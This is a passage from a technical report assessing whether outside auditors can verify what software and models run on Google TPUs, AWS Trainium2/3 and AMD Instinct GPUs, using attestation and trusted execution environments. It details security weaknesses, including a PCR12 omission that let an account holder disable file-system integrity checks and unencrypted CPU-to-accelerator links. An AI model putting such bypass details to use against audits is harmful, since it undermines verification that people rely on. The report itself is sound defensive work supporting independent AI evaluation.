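Ten NCC Group consultants, working remotely, spent 100 person-days on the review. They spent 21 days on the overall architecture in April and May 2025. From June to September they spent 20 days on the cryptography of sessions and attestation, and 44 on selected components, including the relay, the transparency log and the front-end server's source code. The public report took the remaining 15 days.

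The TPU platform was in scope only for the architecture review. In the later phases, the consultants checked some settings of the model-serving software that runs on it, such as whether a crash would save user data to a file. They did not test the TPU's hardware, its firmware or the Titan chip in any phase. Google excluded the AMD SEV-SNP platform and the phone apps from the review, and the consultants did not examine the code of ALTS, the protocol that protects traffic on its way to the TPU.

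Some checks depended on Google's cooperation. The consultants lacked permission to inspect crash reports, so Google shared a screen, crashed three programs and showed that none of them saved its memory. The consultants reviewed more than 370 connections to other Google services, but only lightly, because they knew little about what each service did. They recommended that Google test the running system to confirm that its controls work as designed.

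None of the report's 11 findings was rated high or critical. Three were medium risk, four low and four informational. Two of the medium findings would let an attacker exhaust a program's memory with unwanted messages, and Google said it was working on both. The third was a timing attack in which Google could identify a user by matching a phone's login to its query when no other phone was using the service. Google replied that the service has enough simultaneous users to hide any one of them, and NCC Group understood that a further mitigation was in development.

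The observations about attestation are more relevant to an auditor, although NCC Group did not count most of them as findings:

- A function in the session library, which checks that attestation belongs to the current connection, reported success if there was no successful attestation to check. The consultants said this should not happen in normal use, but they called the function "a bit fragile" and suggested that it return a failure.
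- Google's instructions for tracing a binary back to its source did not explain how to confirm that the signing keys were the right ones. An auditor who followed them would have accepted signatures from any key.
- A tool for checking the log repeated whatever text a user typed in, so an attacker could make it display a false message that a binary was valid. Google said it later fixed this.
- The example data did not require proof that an entry appeared in the public log, which left auditors to check this by hand.

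These faults seem to come from a verification process that Google was still building, as it told the reviewers. The review is reasonable evidence that the design restricts what a single employee can do, but weak evidence about the TPU itself, because the consultants treated Google's chip as trusted and concentrated on the software around it.

### Has outside inspection arrived?

Google promised in November 2025 that a future release would let experts inspect attestation evidence from both the phone and the server, and confirm that it contained only binaries that Google had endorsed and third parties could examine. NCC Group thought public attestation of this kind would have a strong effect. Even if a court ordered Google and a relay company to work together to identify a user, outsiders could probably detect the change in software.

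Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that, in a September 2026 update, Google published a new technical brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Phones "will be able to verify" that the software is authentic before they send personal data. Google also invited privacy specialists to review its security proofs and verification protocols.

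This is progress, but it doesn't settle whether Google has kept its promise. The statement about phones describes what they will do in the future, and a phone that accepts or rejects a server is less useful to an auditor than a copy of the signed evidence. Help Net Security doesn't report that outsiders can obtain the evidence from a TPU machine or the reference values for it. Tom's Hardware found that the September brief still describes the TPU platform as "comparable to a typical TEE", so Google's central claim about the hardware had not changed.

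The update may make the service harder to audit in one respect. Private AI Compute has so far erased all context at the end of each task, but Google plans to add a memory so that an assistant can carry context across sessions. Only the user's devices would hold the keys to decrypt it. An evaluation would then need to record what the memory contained as well as which model produced the answer.

Google has also brought in DigiCert, a certificate company, to act as a neutral root of trust for Google Cloud workloads, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026). This could reduce customers' dependence on Google's signature. But the announcement gives no details of any TPU coverage, which is unlikely for now because Google's documentation rules out attaching TPUs to confidential virtual machines.

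### Apple's system on Google's machines

Google's data centres already host a system that gives outsiders more to inspect. In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices, to Google Cloud. Google Cloud credits technologies from Apple, Intel and NVIDIA alongside its own. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) lists the system's security foundations as Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing, and Google's Titan chip. The list doesn't include TPUs, but this alone doesn't show whether Apple considered them.

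Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its fleet, so old entries cannot be changed. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple also requires attestation from at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple therefore does not rely on Google alone to vouch for the machines, and forging the attestation would take collusion between two vendors or a separate breach of each.

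Apple also said it would publish all the system's binaries and give security researchers access to live machines in a research mode. Google and Apple developed an open-source version of the host software so that others could inspect it. Apple phased in the protections during a preview over the summer, so the system was not yet complete at the time of the June announcements.

Apple still decides which software its devices accept, so an outside auditor is not the verifier. But the system shows that Google can run accelerators in its own data centres while another company holds the list of approved hardware and a second vendor signs part of the evidence. Neither feature appears in the published descriptions of Private AI Compute, and a regulator that wanted stronger evidence from TPUs could ask Google for both.

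### What TPU customers can get today

The hardened platform protects a Google service, but companies that rent TPUs from Google Cloud do not get the same protection. In a statement that AMD published in November 2026, Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, said that TPU 8tx brings hardware-enforced confidential computing to cloud TPUs "for the first time". Trillium and Ironwood, the two generations on general sale, therefore do not offer it to customers.

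TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* also reports that, according to Google's documentation, TPUs currently can't be attached to confidential virtual machines. Neither a customer renting a TPU nor an auditor has a documented way to obtain signed evidence about the accelerator. This affects Anthropic and a growing group of other customers. Google claims nearly 100 customers, and Tom's Hardware reports that Meta recently joined them. Google Cloud does offer confidential NVIDIA GPUs, but a developer that needed to prove an evaluation there would have to move its model from TPUs to those GPUs.

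The same limit applies to TPU 8t and TPU 8i, which Google announced in April 2026 for large-scale training and fast inference, respectively. By Lohmeyer's account, neither will give customers confidential computing. Both use Google's Arm-based Axion processor as the host CPU, but Google's list of confidential virtual machines includes only AMD and Intel processors. As of 14 November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* marked both chips as "coming soon".

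### What Google has announced for TPU 8tx

Google announced TPU 8tx on 9 November 2026, according to Mynavi News' *Google、機密推論向け「TPU 8tx」と2チップ構成の「TPU 8i Max」を発表* (2026). Google presents it as a system for regulated companies and governments that want to run models on their most sensitive data. It uses the same silicon as the 8t but replaces the Axion host with a fifth-generation AMD EPYC processor. Google hasn't explained the change, but Tom's Hardware and TechRadar note that it already uses AMD's technology elsewhere in its confidential computing services.

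The change of host suggests how the protection works. AMD states that the system checks an accelerator's identity and security configuration before letting it read protected memory. Prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the CPU's memory and in transit between the host and the TPUs. During computation, the TPU relies on hardware isolation. The arrangement resembles the direct encrypted path that NVIDIA has announced for Blackwell.

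If the system works as AMD describes, the CPU hardware would keep the host's administrator out, which would fix the main weakness of the older TPU platform. An auditor would no longer have to trust all of the host's software. Tom's Hardware interprets the 8tx as a customer version of the protection in Private AI Compute. That is probably right about its purpose, although the AMD host changes how the protection works.

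Google has not published the details an auditor would most need: which key the TPU signs with, who issues its certificate, and whether a customer can obtain the raw evidence and pass it to someone else. Tom's Hardware notes that details of attestation are missing, and TechRadar also reports that key security details remain unpublished. The host must check the TPU's identity somehow, but if Google performs the check and reports only that it passed, the 8tx will protect customers' data without giving auditors much they can use.

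It is also unclear whether traffic between chips is protected. AMD's description of data in transit mentions the host and the accelerators but not Google's inter-chip links. The 8tx's Boardfly network connects any two of 1,024 chips in at most seven steps, compared with 16 in the 8t's network. The shorter routes speed up inference but don't affect whether the traffic is encrypted.

Google says the 8tx has up to two times lower latency than the 8t and almost no performance penalty from confidential computing. But the 8t has a slower network for this kind of work, so comparing the two can't isolate the slowdown from the security features. A fair test would run the same 8tx with confidential mode on and off, as independent teams have done with Blackwell. No outsider has published such a test of the 8tx, since nobody outside Google is known to have the hardware.

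Google has given no price or delivery date, and its product page lists the 8tx as "coming soon". According to TechRadar, the site ServeTheHome links the choice of processor to Google's 2027 qualification schedule. That would fit a launch in 2027, but Google has not confirmed one.

Even after its release, the 8tx would cover only part of what developers do. Google recommends it for inference, small-scale training such as fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. For the largest training runs, Google offers the 8t, which combines 9,600 chips in a single pod. A developer could use the 8tx to prove how it evaluated a model, and perhaps how it adapted the model after the initial training, but the initial training would still run on chips without the feature.

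### The six tests, by generation

The hardened platform is closest to passing test 4, the hardware-rooted signature, because Titan holds factory keys and the system already uses them in production. The table omits TPUs before Trillium because Google dates its TPU security architecture to that generation.

| Test | Private AI Compute (Trillium onwards) | Cloud TPUs (Trillium, Ironwood, 8t, 8i) | TPU 8tx |
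|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory isolation | Google claims it; no public description of the mechanism | Not offered to customers | Announced |
| 2. Host link | No public description for the link between CPU and TPU | Not offered to customers | Encryption announced |
| 3. Scale-up links | No public description | Not offered to customers | Not specified |
| 4. Hardware-rooted signature | Yes, through Titan | Not offered to customers | Likely, given the identity check; no details of the key |
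| 5. Checks by an outsider | Not established; public digests, but no published reference values | No | Nothing published |
| 6. On sale and tested | In use by Google, not for rent; design review in 2025 | Trillium and Ironwood on sale without the feature; 8t and 8i "coming soon" | "Coming soon"; no independent tests |

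## Can an outsider verify what runs on AWS Trainium?

An outsider can verify which software a Trainium2 machine started with, but not the state of the Trainium2 chip. Since September 2025, AWS customers have been able to get a signed attestation document that identifies the machine's software image, and an auditor can check the signature on its own computer. The document has no entry for the chip, so the auditor has to trust AWS about the chip's state. AWS designed the chip, owns the machine and wrote the software that signs the document. As of July 2026, AWS did not list the newer Trainium3 machines as supporting this attestation.

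### How AWS keeps its own staff out

Customers rent Trainium chips as part of a virtual machine, called an instance, on AWS's computing service, EC2. All modern EC2 servers use the Nitro System, hardware and software that AWS designed to keep its own staff from accessing customers' data.

In a conventional cloud server, the main processor runs customers' virtual machines alongside the provider's programs for networking, storage and management. Anyone who can log in to those programs may be able to reach customers' memory. AWS moved these functions onto dedicated boards called Nitro Cards. The main processor now runs only the customers' machines and the Nitro Hypervisor, a small program that assigns memory and processor time to each machine. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that the cards are physically separate from the main board, although they usually share its enclosure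 and power supply. The Nitro Security Chip is the root of trust and guards the server's firmware against unauthorised changes.

According to AWS's *Confidential computing*, nobody can log in to these servers or read an instance's memory. Staff doing maintenance must use a limited set of authenticated and audited commands, none of which can reach customer data. The hypervisor gives each instance a direct connection to its accelerators. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) claims that this confidentiality extends to "AI accelerators by design", and AWS tells customers that its operators have no mechanism to access data that customers send to an accelerator.

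Customers get this protection automatically on every Nitro-based instance. But they get no evidence to show an auditor, only AWS's description of the design and a promise in its service terms.

### Enclaves and attested instances

AWS offers two other features that do produce signed evidence. Both also let customers lock out their own administrators, which the basic Nitro design does not do. This matters in an audit because the customer is the developer being audited.

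The older feature, Nitro Enclaves, lets a customer create a small virtual machine, called an enclave, from part of an instance's processor and memory. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, an enclave has no permanent storage, external network access or interactive login, and can communicate only with its parent instance.

An enclave cannot use an accelerator because it has only a CPU, memory and the local connection. Alex Graf, an AWS engineer, explained this in a talk at the company's 2025 re:Invent conference, transcribed by Kazuya in *Demystify attestation*. He therefore recommended the newer feature, instance attestation, to anyone who needs a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues ran their audit prototype on CPUs because enclaves cannot use accelerators.

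AWS released instance attestation on 23 September 2025 and said it covered "instances with AI chips and GPUs" (AWS, 2025). It uses NitroTPM, AWS's virtual version of a trusted platform module, a standard component that records what software a computer starts. William Yap, a product manager at AWS, explained the reasoning in another re:Invent talk, which appears in Zenn's *Protecting Data in Use with Nitro Enclaves and EC2 Instance Attestation*. He said AI customers wanted accelerators, networking and storage, and an enclave with all of these would have looked much like an ordinary instance, so AWS brought the enclave's attestation to ordinary instances.

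When AWS describes Trainium as protected "by design", it means that its own staff are excluded. An auditor who wants signed evidence from a Trainium machine has to use NitroTPM.

### How the evidence unlocks a model

The customer first builds an attestable Amazon Machine Image (AMI). An AMI is the disk image from which an instance starts, and an attestable one comes with a hash that represents its entire contents, according to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*. Graf explained that the build tool packs the core of the operating system and its start-up instructions into a single boot file, and those instructions contain a hash of the main file system. A change to any program in the image therefore changes the hash of the boot file.

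As the instance starts, NitroTPM records hashes in numbered slots called platform configuration registers (PCRs). AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* identifies three that can show whether an instance started from the approved image:

- **PCR4** contains the hash of the boot file, and so identifies the whole image.
- **PCR12** contains the hash of the command line passed to the boot file, which reveals any instructions added at start-up.
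- **PCR7** contains the hash of the machine's Secure Boot policy, which determines whose signed boot files it will accept.

A customer can check either PCR4 and PCR12 together or PCR7 alone. PCR7 is convenient because it stays the same when the customer updates the software. It is weaker for an audit because it shows who approved the image, not which image ran. AWS warns that old images keep passing a PCR7 check until the customer changes the certificate.

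The instance can then request an attestation document, which the Nitro Hypervisor signs. This document contains the PCR values, the time, an identifier for the Nitro module that issued it and a chain of certificates. It can also include a nonce, a public key and up to 1,024 bytes of other data. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* gives the full format.

Developers can use this document to make sure that a model's weights open only on an approved image. They store the weights in encrypted form and leave the key with AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes how KMS releases the key:

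1. The developer writes the approved image's PCR values into the policy for the key.
2. The instance requests an attestation document that includes a public key, and keeps the matching private key.
3. It sends the document to KMS and asks to decrypt the key for the weights.
4. KMS compares the PCR values in the document with those in the policy.
5. If they match, KMS encrypts its reply with the public key from the document, so anyone who intercepts the reply can't use it.

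The instance can now decrypt the weights and load them onto its accelerators.

An auditor could protect its test questions in the same way and release them only to an image it has read. It wouldn't have to use KMS, because AWS publishes the root certificate and the steps for checking an attestation document. But AWS provides no ready-made verifier for other services, so the auditor would have to build one. AWS also tells verifiers to turn off checks for revoked certificates, whereas NVIDIA runs an online service for such checks.

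### What the evidence leaves out

PCR4 identifies the image, but the machine loads the weights after it starts, so software inside the image has to measure them. A sample application, *sample mpc app using aws nitrotpm*, records a measurement of the model in PCR15. An auditor could therefore obtain workload attestation on Trainium2 if the image includes this step and the auditor has checked that it works.

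Like other start-up measurements, the PCR values don't reflect changes made while the machine is running. Yap recommended preventing such changes by leaving remote-login software out of the image, making the file system read-only and adding a firewall. AWS leaves these choices to the customer, so an auditor must read the image's contents as well as compare its hash.

Mondoo's security advisory *GHSA-xrv8-2pf5-f3q7* reports that AWS's tool for calculating reference values originally left out PCR12. If a customer's key policy also left it out and Secure Boot was off, someone who controlled the AWS account could add a start-up command that disabled the integrity check on the main file system without changing PCR4. Version 1.1.0 of the tool added PCR12. In ordinary use this attack requires a rogue administrator, but in an audit the developer being audited would normally control the account.

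Some gaps are beyond the customer's control. PCR0 and PCR1 are meant to measure the initial boot code, which AWS controls, but AWS keeps their values constant so that it can update the code safely. As a result, an auditor can't tell when the code has changed. The document also has no measurement of the Nitro Hypervisor, even though the hypervisor signs it.

The document also has no field that identifies the accelerator, its firmware or its settings. Yap said that AI chips are inside the instance's protected boundary, but this describes the architecture, and the document doesn't measure it. Trainium may have a key that AWS uses internally, but AWS's attestation instructions don't mention one, and a customer who follows them receives no signature from the chip.

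### What AWS promised and what it delivered

AWS set out a more ambitious plan in April 2024, listing three principles for secure AI infrastructure: the operator must have no access to a customer's AI data, customers must be able to shut out their own staff, and the links between devices must be protected. AWS said that Nitro already met the first principle and that enclaves met the second, but only on CPUs. It planned to extend the enclaves' "end-to-end encrypted flow" to Trainium2 and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. AWSInsider (2024) reported the same plan.

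Instance attestation provides much of this. A developer can send encrypted weights to a Trainium2 machine and have KMS release the key only if the machine is running the expected software. But the documented process decrypts the weights inside the instance, before they reach the chip, and AWS's attestation guides don't describe encryption between the CPU and the accelerator.

It is harder to tell whether AWS has met the third principle. In 2024 it said that Trainium2 offered secure communications between devices, but didn't explain how. It also limited the encryption requirement to "externally accessible" links without defining the term. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* says that AWS encrypts all traffic over EFA, the network that connects servers. That statement doesn't cover NeuronLink, which connects the 64 Trainium2 chips within an UltraServer, so an auditor can't assume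 that a model spread across those chips has the same protection.

Support for NitroTPM also varies by generation. As of 24 July 2026, AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* listed the Trainium2 instance types Trn2 and Trn2u. It did not list Trn1, which uses the first Trainium chip, or Trn3, which uses Trainium3. This list is better evidence than the statement by one of the re:Invent speakers that the feature worked on all instance types, because it is more recent and names each supported type.

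This leaves out a large and growing part of the fleet. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 2 December 2025 that Trainium3 machines were generally available. Each can combine up to 144 chips, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). They use a new switch and a faster NeuronLink, which AWS rates at 2 terabytes per second per chip. AWS could add Trn3 to the NitroTPM list later, because NitroTPM is a feature of the instance, not the chip. But a developer that moved an evaluation from Trainium2 to Trainium3 in July 2026 would have lost the documented way to attest to it.

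AWS has announced that Trainium4 will support NVLink Fusion, NVIDIA's technology for connecting other companies' chips. NVIDIA encrypts NVLink between its own Blackwell GPUs, but that doesn't mean the encryption will work on Trainium4 or that the chip will sign evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both ordered Trainium4, so these details will affect what auditors can check at both companies.

AWS already uses instance attestation in Mantle, software that runs models for Amazon Bedrock. AWS sells access to models from several developers through Bedrock. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that NitroTPM measurements are used to attest the parts of Mantle that handle weights and customers' prompts. Model developers have no access to the account that runs the models, so a developer couldn't replace a model there without AWS's involvement. But AWS doesn't specify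 which chips Mantle uses or describe a way for customers to obtain the signed measurements.

### When the host signs for the accelerator

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, is the clearest public analysis of this kind of design. Pattern Labs, a security company, has since renamed itself Irregular. Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium, so it has a practical interest in whether outsiders can verify what runs there.

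Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include an accelerator in a TEE. The accelerator can have its own TEE, in which case it isolates its memory, decrypts incoming data, disables its debugging features and signs evidence. If only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, the CPU forwards data it can't read and needs no TEE. Otherwise, a second TEE on the CPU decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator. NVIDIA's H100 works with a confidential virtual machine in this way.

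For accelerators without these features, Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose "bridging", in which the CPU's TEE handles the decrypted data and treats the accelerator as an extension of itself. The processor or hypervisor can enforce this by letting only the TEE use the connection to the accelerator. A simpler option, which AWS's instance attestation follows, is to treat the whole virtual machine as the TEE, which automatically puts the accelerator inside the boundary. But this also puts the operating system and all its services inside the boundary, where a flaw in any of them could expose the AI model.

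Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bridging is "not airtight", because data travels from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted and may be open to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. They say a secure version also needs memory encryption, isolation inside the accelerator and a way to disable the accelerator's debugging features. AWS encrypts the main memory of instances with recent processors. The other two depend on the accelerator, and a NitroTPM document doesn't cover either, so an auditor can't check whether Trainium has them.

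Other parts of the design could make an audit easier. Anthropic has been exploring a small "model loader and invoker" for accelerators that don't fully support confidential computing. Only this program can see decrypted data. It passes the data to the accelerator and returns encrypted results, and the rest of the system can only send it requests. An auditor would have much less code to read than in a complete model-serving system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest writing the loader so that it works with many models and contains no secrets, which would let the developer show the source code to everyone involved.

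Whoever compiles the loader could still add something that isn't in the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the program separately and compares the results. They also point out that an attacker who takes over a customer's AWS administrator account can rewrite a KMS policy and decrypt whatever the policy protects. In an audit, the developer's staff can do the same in the developer's account. This matters little for the weights, which the developer already has, but the auditor should keep the key to its questions in a separate account or on its own server.

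The table compares what an auditor has to trust on a Trainium2 machine and on an H100 with a confidential virtual machine.

| Part of the system | Trainium2 with NitroTPM | H100 with a confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the virtual machine | AWS's hypervisor and Nitro hardware | AMD's or Intel's processor |
| Software inside the machine | The whole image, which the auditor can inspect and measure | The same |
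| Link to the accelerator | A direct connection; no encryption in the attestation guides | Encrypted |
| Accelerator firmware | Trusted without a measurement | Signed measurements, which the auditor compares with NVIDIA's reference values |
| Who signs the evidence | AWS | AMD or Intel for the CPU, NVIDIA for the GPU |

Both designs require trust in closed firmware, but with the H100, the auditor at least receives a measurement of that firmware from a company that normally doesn't operate the machine.

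*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (2023) describes hardware extensions that add a TEE to Graphcore's chips, and reports strong protection with low overhead. This approach requires changes to the chip's hardware, so it could inform a future Trainium but couldn't protect the Trainium chips already in data centres. Measurements on NVIDIA hardware also suggest that a chip-level TEE need not be slow. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) used an unaudited research prototype and found that confidential mode on an H100 added just under 1% to response times for a 32-billion-parameter model with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. AWS puts the difference in speed between a Nitro virtual machine and direct use of the hardware at a single-digit percentage. These figures aren't directly comparable, but none suggests that speed should decide between the two designs.

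### Does Trainium need a TEE of its own?

AWS argues that Nitro already provides what a TEE is for. If nobody can log in to the host or read its memory, there is much less need to protect an accelerator from that host. Customers also get this protection without changing their code.

Wilson, a vice president at Amazon, cites outside checks and mathematical proofs in support. NCC Group reviewed Nitro's architecture in 2023 and affirmed AWS's security claims. In 2026 AWS introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines apart and comes with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that its code does so correctly. This evidence is more rigorous than what most security products have.

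Another advantage of Nitro, which AWS doesn't emphasise, is that an independent developer renting Trainium from AWS neither operates the host nor signs the evidence. The developer also lacks the unsupervised physical access to the machine that it would have in its own data centre. AWS doesn't support NitroTPM on Outposts, the servers it installs on customers' premises. An audit of Anthropic on Trainium2 therefore has a better starting point than an audit of Gemini on Google's TPUs, where Google would be checking itself.

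AWS writes, operates and signs the layer that everything else depends on. If AWS changed the hypervisor, by choice or under a court order, the new version could read a customer's memory and still sign attestation documents with the expected PCR values. An intruder who stole the signing key could also forge these documents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders can find it hard to verify a provider's limits on operator access, and cite an independent review as the check on Nitro.

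The available checks don't fully answer this objection. NCC Group's review came two years before instance attestation, so it can't have tested the finished feature. The proofs cover the Isolation Engine's code, but the attestation document contains no measurement of that code, so an auditor can't use the document to confirm that a particular server runs it. AWS could narrow this gap by measuring its own boot code and hypervisor and publishing the reference values.

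AWS also has a stake in what an audit finds. Given the size of Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, AWS would lose a great deal if an audit forced Anthropic to withdraw a model. This doesn't mean AWS would falsify evidence, since being found out would put its whole cloud business at risk. But a regulator would normally want a more independent signer, and AWS wouldn't be independent at all if Amazon had developed the model itself.

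A TEE on the chip would solve only part of this problem. It would let an auditor check Trainium's firmware and make it harder for a compromised hypervisor to tamper with a run. But AWS would presumably issue the chip's key too, so both signatures would come from one company. AWS would have to add evidence from another company, such as the CPU maker, to meet a rule like Apple's, which requires two independent vendors.

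### The six tests, by generation

Trainium2 comes closest to passing on test 5, because an auditor can check the document's signature and the customer's software. The table omits the first-generation Trainium because AWS doesn't list it as supporting NitroTPM.

| Test | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory isolation | Claimed through Nitro; the evidence doesn't cover isolation inside the chip | Claimed through Nitro | Not established |
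| 2. Host link | Direct connection to the instance; encryption not established | Not established | Not established |
| 3. Scale-up links | AWS claimed secure links in 2024; no mechanism given | Not established | NVLink Fusion support announced; encryption not established |
| 4. Hardware-rooted signature | None documented for the chip; Nitro signs for the instance | None documented for the chip | Not established |
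| 5. Checks by an outsider | Partly: yes for the customer's software, no for AWS's own layer or the chip | No; not on the NitroTPM list in July 2026 | Not established |
| 6. On sale and tested | Attestation on sale since September 2025; the 2023 review of Nitro predates it | Chip on sale since December 2025, without listed attestation support | Announced |

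## Can an outsider verify what runs on an AMD GPU?

As of November 2026, public evidence doesn't show that an outsider can verify what runs on an AMD GPU. AMD says its MI455X GPU, launched in July 2026, has much of the hardware an audit would need, including a trusted execution environment (TEE) and encrypted links to other GPUs. But its description of the chip doesn't explain how anyone outside the machine would obtain signed evidence or check it. GPUs in the previous generation, the MI350 series, can attest to their identity, but AMD's datasheet for the series doesn't mention a TEE.

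### AMD's CPUs and AMD's GPUs

A service that advertises AMD confidential computing may be referring only to AMD's EPYC CPUs, not its Instinct GPUs. EPYC CPUs offer confidential computing through a protection called SEV, and AMD (2023) dates its first version to 2016. Major cloud providers now sell confidential virtual machines based on SEV, according to AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026).

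EPYC CPUs also host NVIDIA GPUs, whose confidential mode requires a confidential CPU, as Gu and colleagues note. NVIDIA's documented configurations include a Dell server with two EPYC processors and eight NVIDIA cards. That server contains no AMD GPU, so its security can't be used to judge Instinct GPUs.

A confidential CPU can't make up for a GPU that has no protection of its own. AMD says that SEV-SNP, the current version of SEV, normally treats every device access as if it came from the host, so a device can reach only the virtual machine memory that the host can also read.

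### MI300 and MI350

AMD's May 2025 datasheet for the MI350X lists security features for the MI350 series, which also includes the MI355X. Secure boot allows only trusted firmware to run, and a related feature protects firmware updates and recovery. The GPU also supports device identity and attestation based on DICE, a standard for deriving a device's keys from a hardware secret and the firmware it boots.

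The feature is device attestation, so it couldn't show an auditor which model ran on the chip. AMD calls it "platform-level", which may mean that the server checks its own GPUs. The datasheet doesn't specify whether anyone outside the server can get the evidence.

The datasheet also describes two kinds of isolation. The first splits one GPU into as many as eight partitions so that several virtual machines can share it. This protects tenants from each other, but the host's driver usually still controls the whole GPU, so partitioning wouldn't protect an audit from a developer that operates its own servers.

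The second is "Infinity Fabric Link security", which helps protect communication between GPUs. AMD doesn't specify whether this means encryption or only rules about which GPUs can exchange data.

AMD presents the MI350X as an upgrade for systems built around the older MI300 series, but doesn't say which security features the two generations share. It is therefore unclear what an MI300 can attest to. This matters for Meta and Microsoft because many of their AMD chips probably predate the MI350.

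### What AMD claims for the MI455X

AMD makes much stronger claims for the MI455X. The chip's main public description is a 24-page white paper on its architecture, CDNA 5, which covers security in a few short paragraphs. In it, AMD says the chip has a root of trust in its silicon and supports SPDM, a standard protocol that devices use to prove their identity and report measurements of their firmware. AMD also says the GPU supports a TEE with "Trusted I/O" to keep data confidential and unaltered.

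AMD also states that a virtual machine doesn't need to trust the host's operating system, and that if the machine uses several GPUs, the protection covers traffic between them. These are the right kind of claims for an audit, but the white paper doesn't describe how the GPU keeps the host out of its memory. It also doesn't explain whether the TEE works when the operator splits a GPU into partitions, which both the MI455X and the MI350 support.

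The MI455X goes into Helios, AMD's design for a rack in which 72 GPUs work as one machine. The scale-up links between the GPUs use UALink over Ethernet, an open alternative to NVLink. A cryptographic unit in each GPU's link interface can encrypt the traffic with AES-256-GCM, a standard method that also detects alterations.

All of this traffic passes through 12 switches in six trays, and each tray has a small computer that helps manage its switches. The GPUs encrypt the traffic, so a compromised switch shouldn't be able to read it unless it obtains the keys. AMD doesn't explain who creates the keys or how one GPU confirms that it is connected to another genuine GPU.

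The encryption is also optional, though AMD's launch announcement lists "encrypted GPU-to-GPU links" without saying so (AMD, 2026). An operator could presumably leave the links unencrypted, so an auditor would need signed evidence that encryption was on during the run. AMD doesn't specify whether the GPU's measurements include this setting.

The layout of AMD's Helios rack creates more work for an auditor. The rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and one CPU. An ordinary virtual machine runs on a single server, so a model that used the whole rack would probably need 18 confidential virtual machines. The auditor would have to check evidence from 18 CPUs and 72 GPUs, and confirm that all of these chips were working on the same job. AMD designed the rack so that technicians can replace a failed tray while other work continues. If an evaluation resumed on a replacement tray, the auditor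 would need fresh evidence from the new hardware.

AMD goes further on its Helios product page, promising "continuous attestation at every layer" and encrypted memory. But the page doesn't specify how often the checks take place or who receives the results. "Encrypted memory" could refer to the GPU's own memory, which would go beyond what NVIDIA offers on Hopper and Blackwell, or only to the CPU's memory, which SEV already encrypts.

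### How a confidential virtual machine admits a GPU

SEV-TIO extends AMD's SEV-SNP to bring a device inside the protection of a confidential virtual machine. It works with any device that follows TDISP, an industry standard for this purpose. The AMD Secure Processor, a small processor inside the EPYC chip, manages the procedure because the host is untrusted.

AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025) sets out the steps, which for a GPU would be as follows:

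1. The host asks the Secure Processor to connect to the GPU. The Secure Processor and the GPU open an encrypted session, based on an identity key that the GPU's manufacturer has certified. They also set up encryption on the PCIe link between the CPU and the GPU.
2. The host assigns the GPU to the virtual machine and maps the GPU's control registers into the machine's private address space.
3. At the host's request, the Secure Processor tells the GPU to lock its security settings and then to start. The GPU still can't reach the virtual machine's private memory, and the virtual machine can't yet use the GPU's registers.
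4. The host passes three records to the virtual machine. They are the GPU's certificates, a report with measurements of its firmware and settings, and a report that shows where its registers should appear in memory.
5. The virtual machine asks the Secure Processor for hashes of these records and compares them with what it received. A mismatch would reveal that the host had altered something. The reply also shows whether the measurements date from after the GPU locked its settings.
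6. If the virtual machine accepts the evidence, it asks the Secure Processor to confirm that the registers are in the right place and to make them usable.
7. The virtual machine then asks the Secure Processor to grant the GPU access to its private memory. The IOMMU, the part of the CPU that controls which memory each device can reach, enforces this permission.

The GPU can now read and write private memory directly. This avoids the staging buffers that the H100 uses, and could make transfers faster. The host carries messages between the Secure Processor and the GPU throughout, but encryption stops it from reading or changing them. If the host tries to change a locked setting, the GPU either rejects the change or enters an error state and loses access to the virtual machine's memory. The GPU must erase the virtual machine's data before the host can assign the GPU to anyone else.

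In AMD's 2023 description, the GPU stays idle until the virtual machine has accepted it. The 2025 specification starts the GPU earlier and relies on the CPU to block access. In both versions, the GPU receives no private data until the virtual machine accepts it. AMD describes the features in the 2023 paper as goals, and calls the 2025 specification a technical preview that could change in ways that break existing software.

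In an audit, the developer controls the virtual machine, so the auditor also needs the CPU's evidence about which software made the decision in step 6. The auditor would still want its own nonce in the GPU's evidence, because the check in step 5 relates only to when the GPU locked its settings.

AMD leaves the customer to decide which certificates and measurements to accept. It notes that a virtual machine can delegate the certificate check to a remote party. An auditor could be that party, but would still need the GPU manufacturer's reference values.

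The host can also interrupt a run at any time by taking the GPU away from the virtual machine. A fault in the host's memory settings interrupts a run too, because it makes the CPU block all traffic between the virtual machine and its devices. The virtual machine's writes to the GPU's registers then disappear without an error message, and every bit it reads from them is a one. Unless the evaluation software recognises this as a failed run, it could record meaningless results.

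### The link between the MI455X and its CPU

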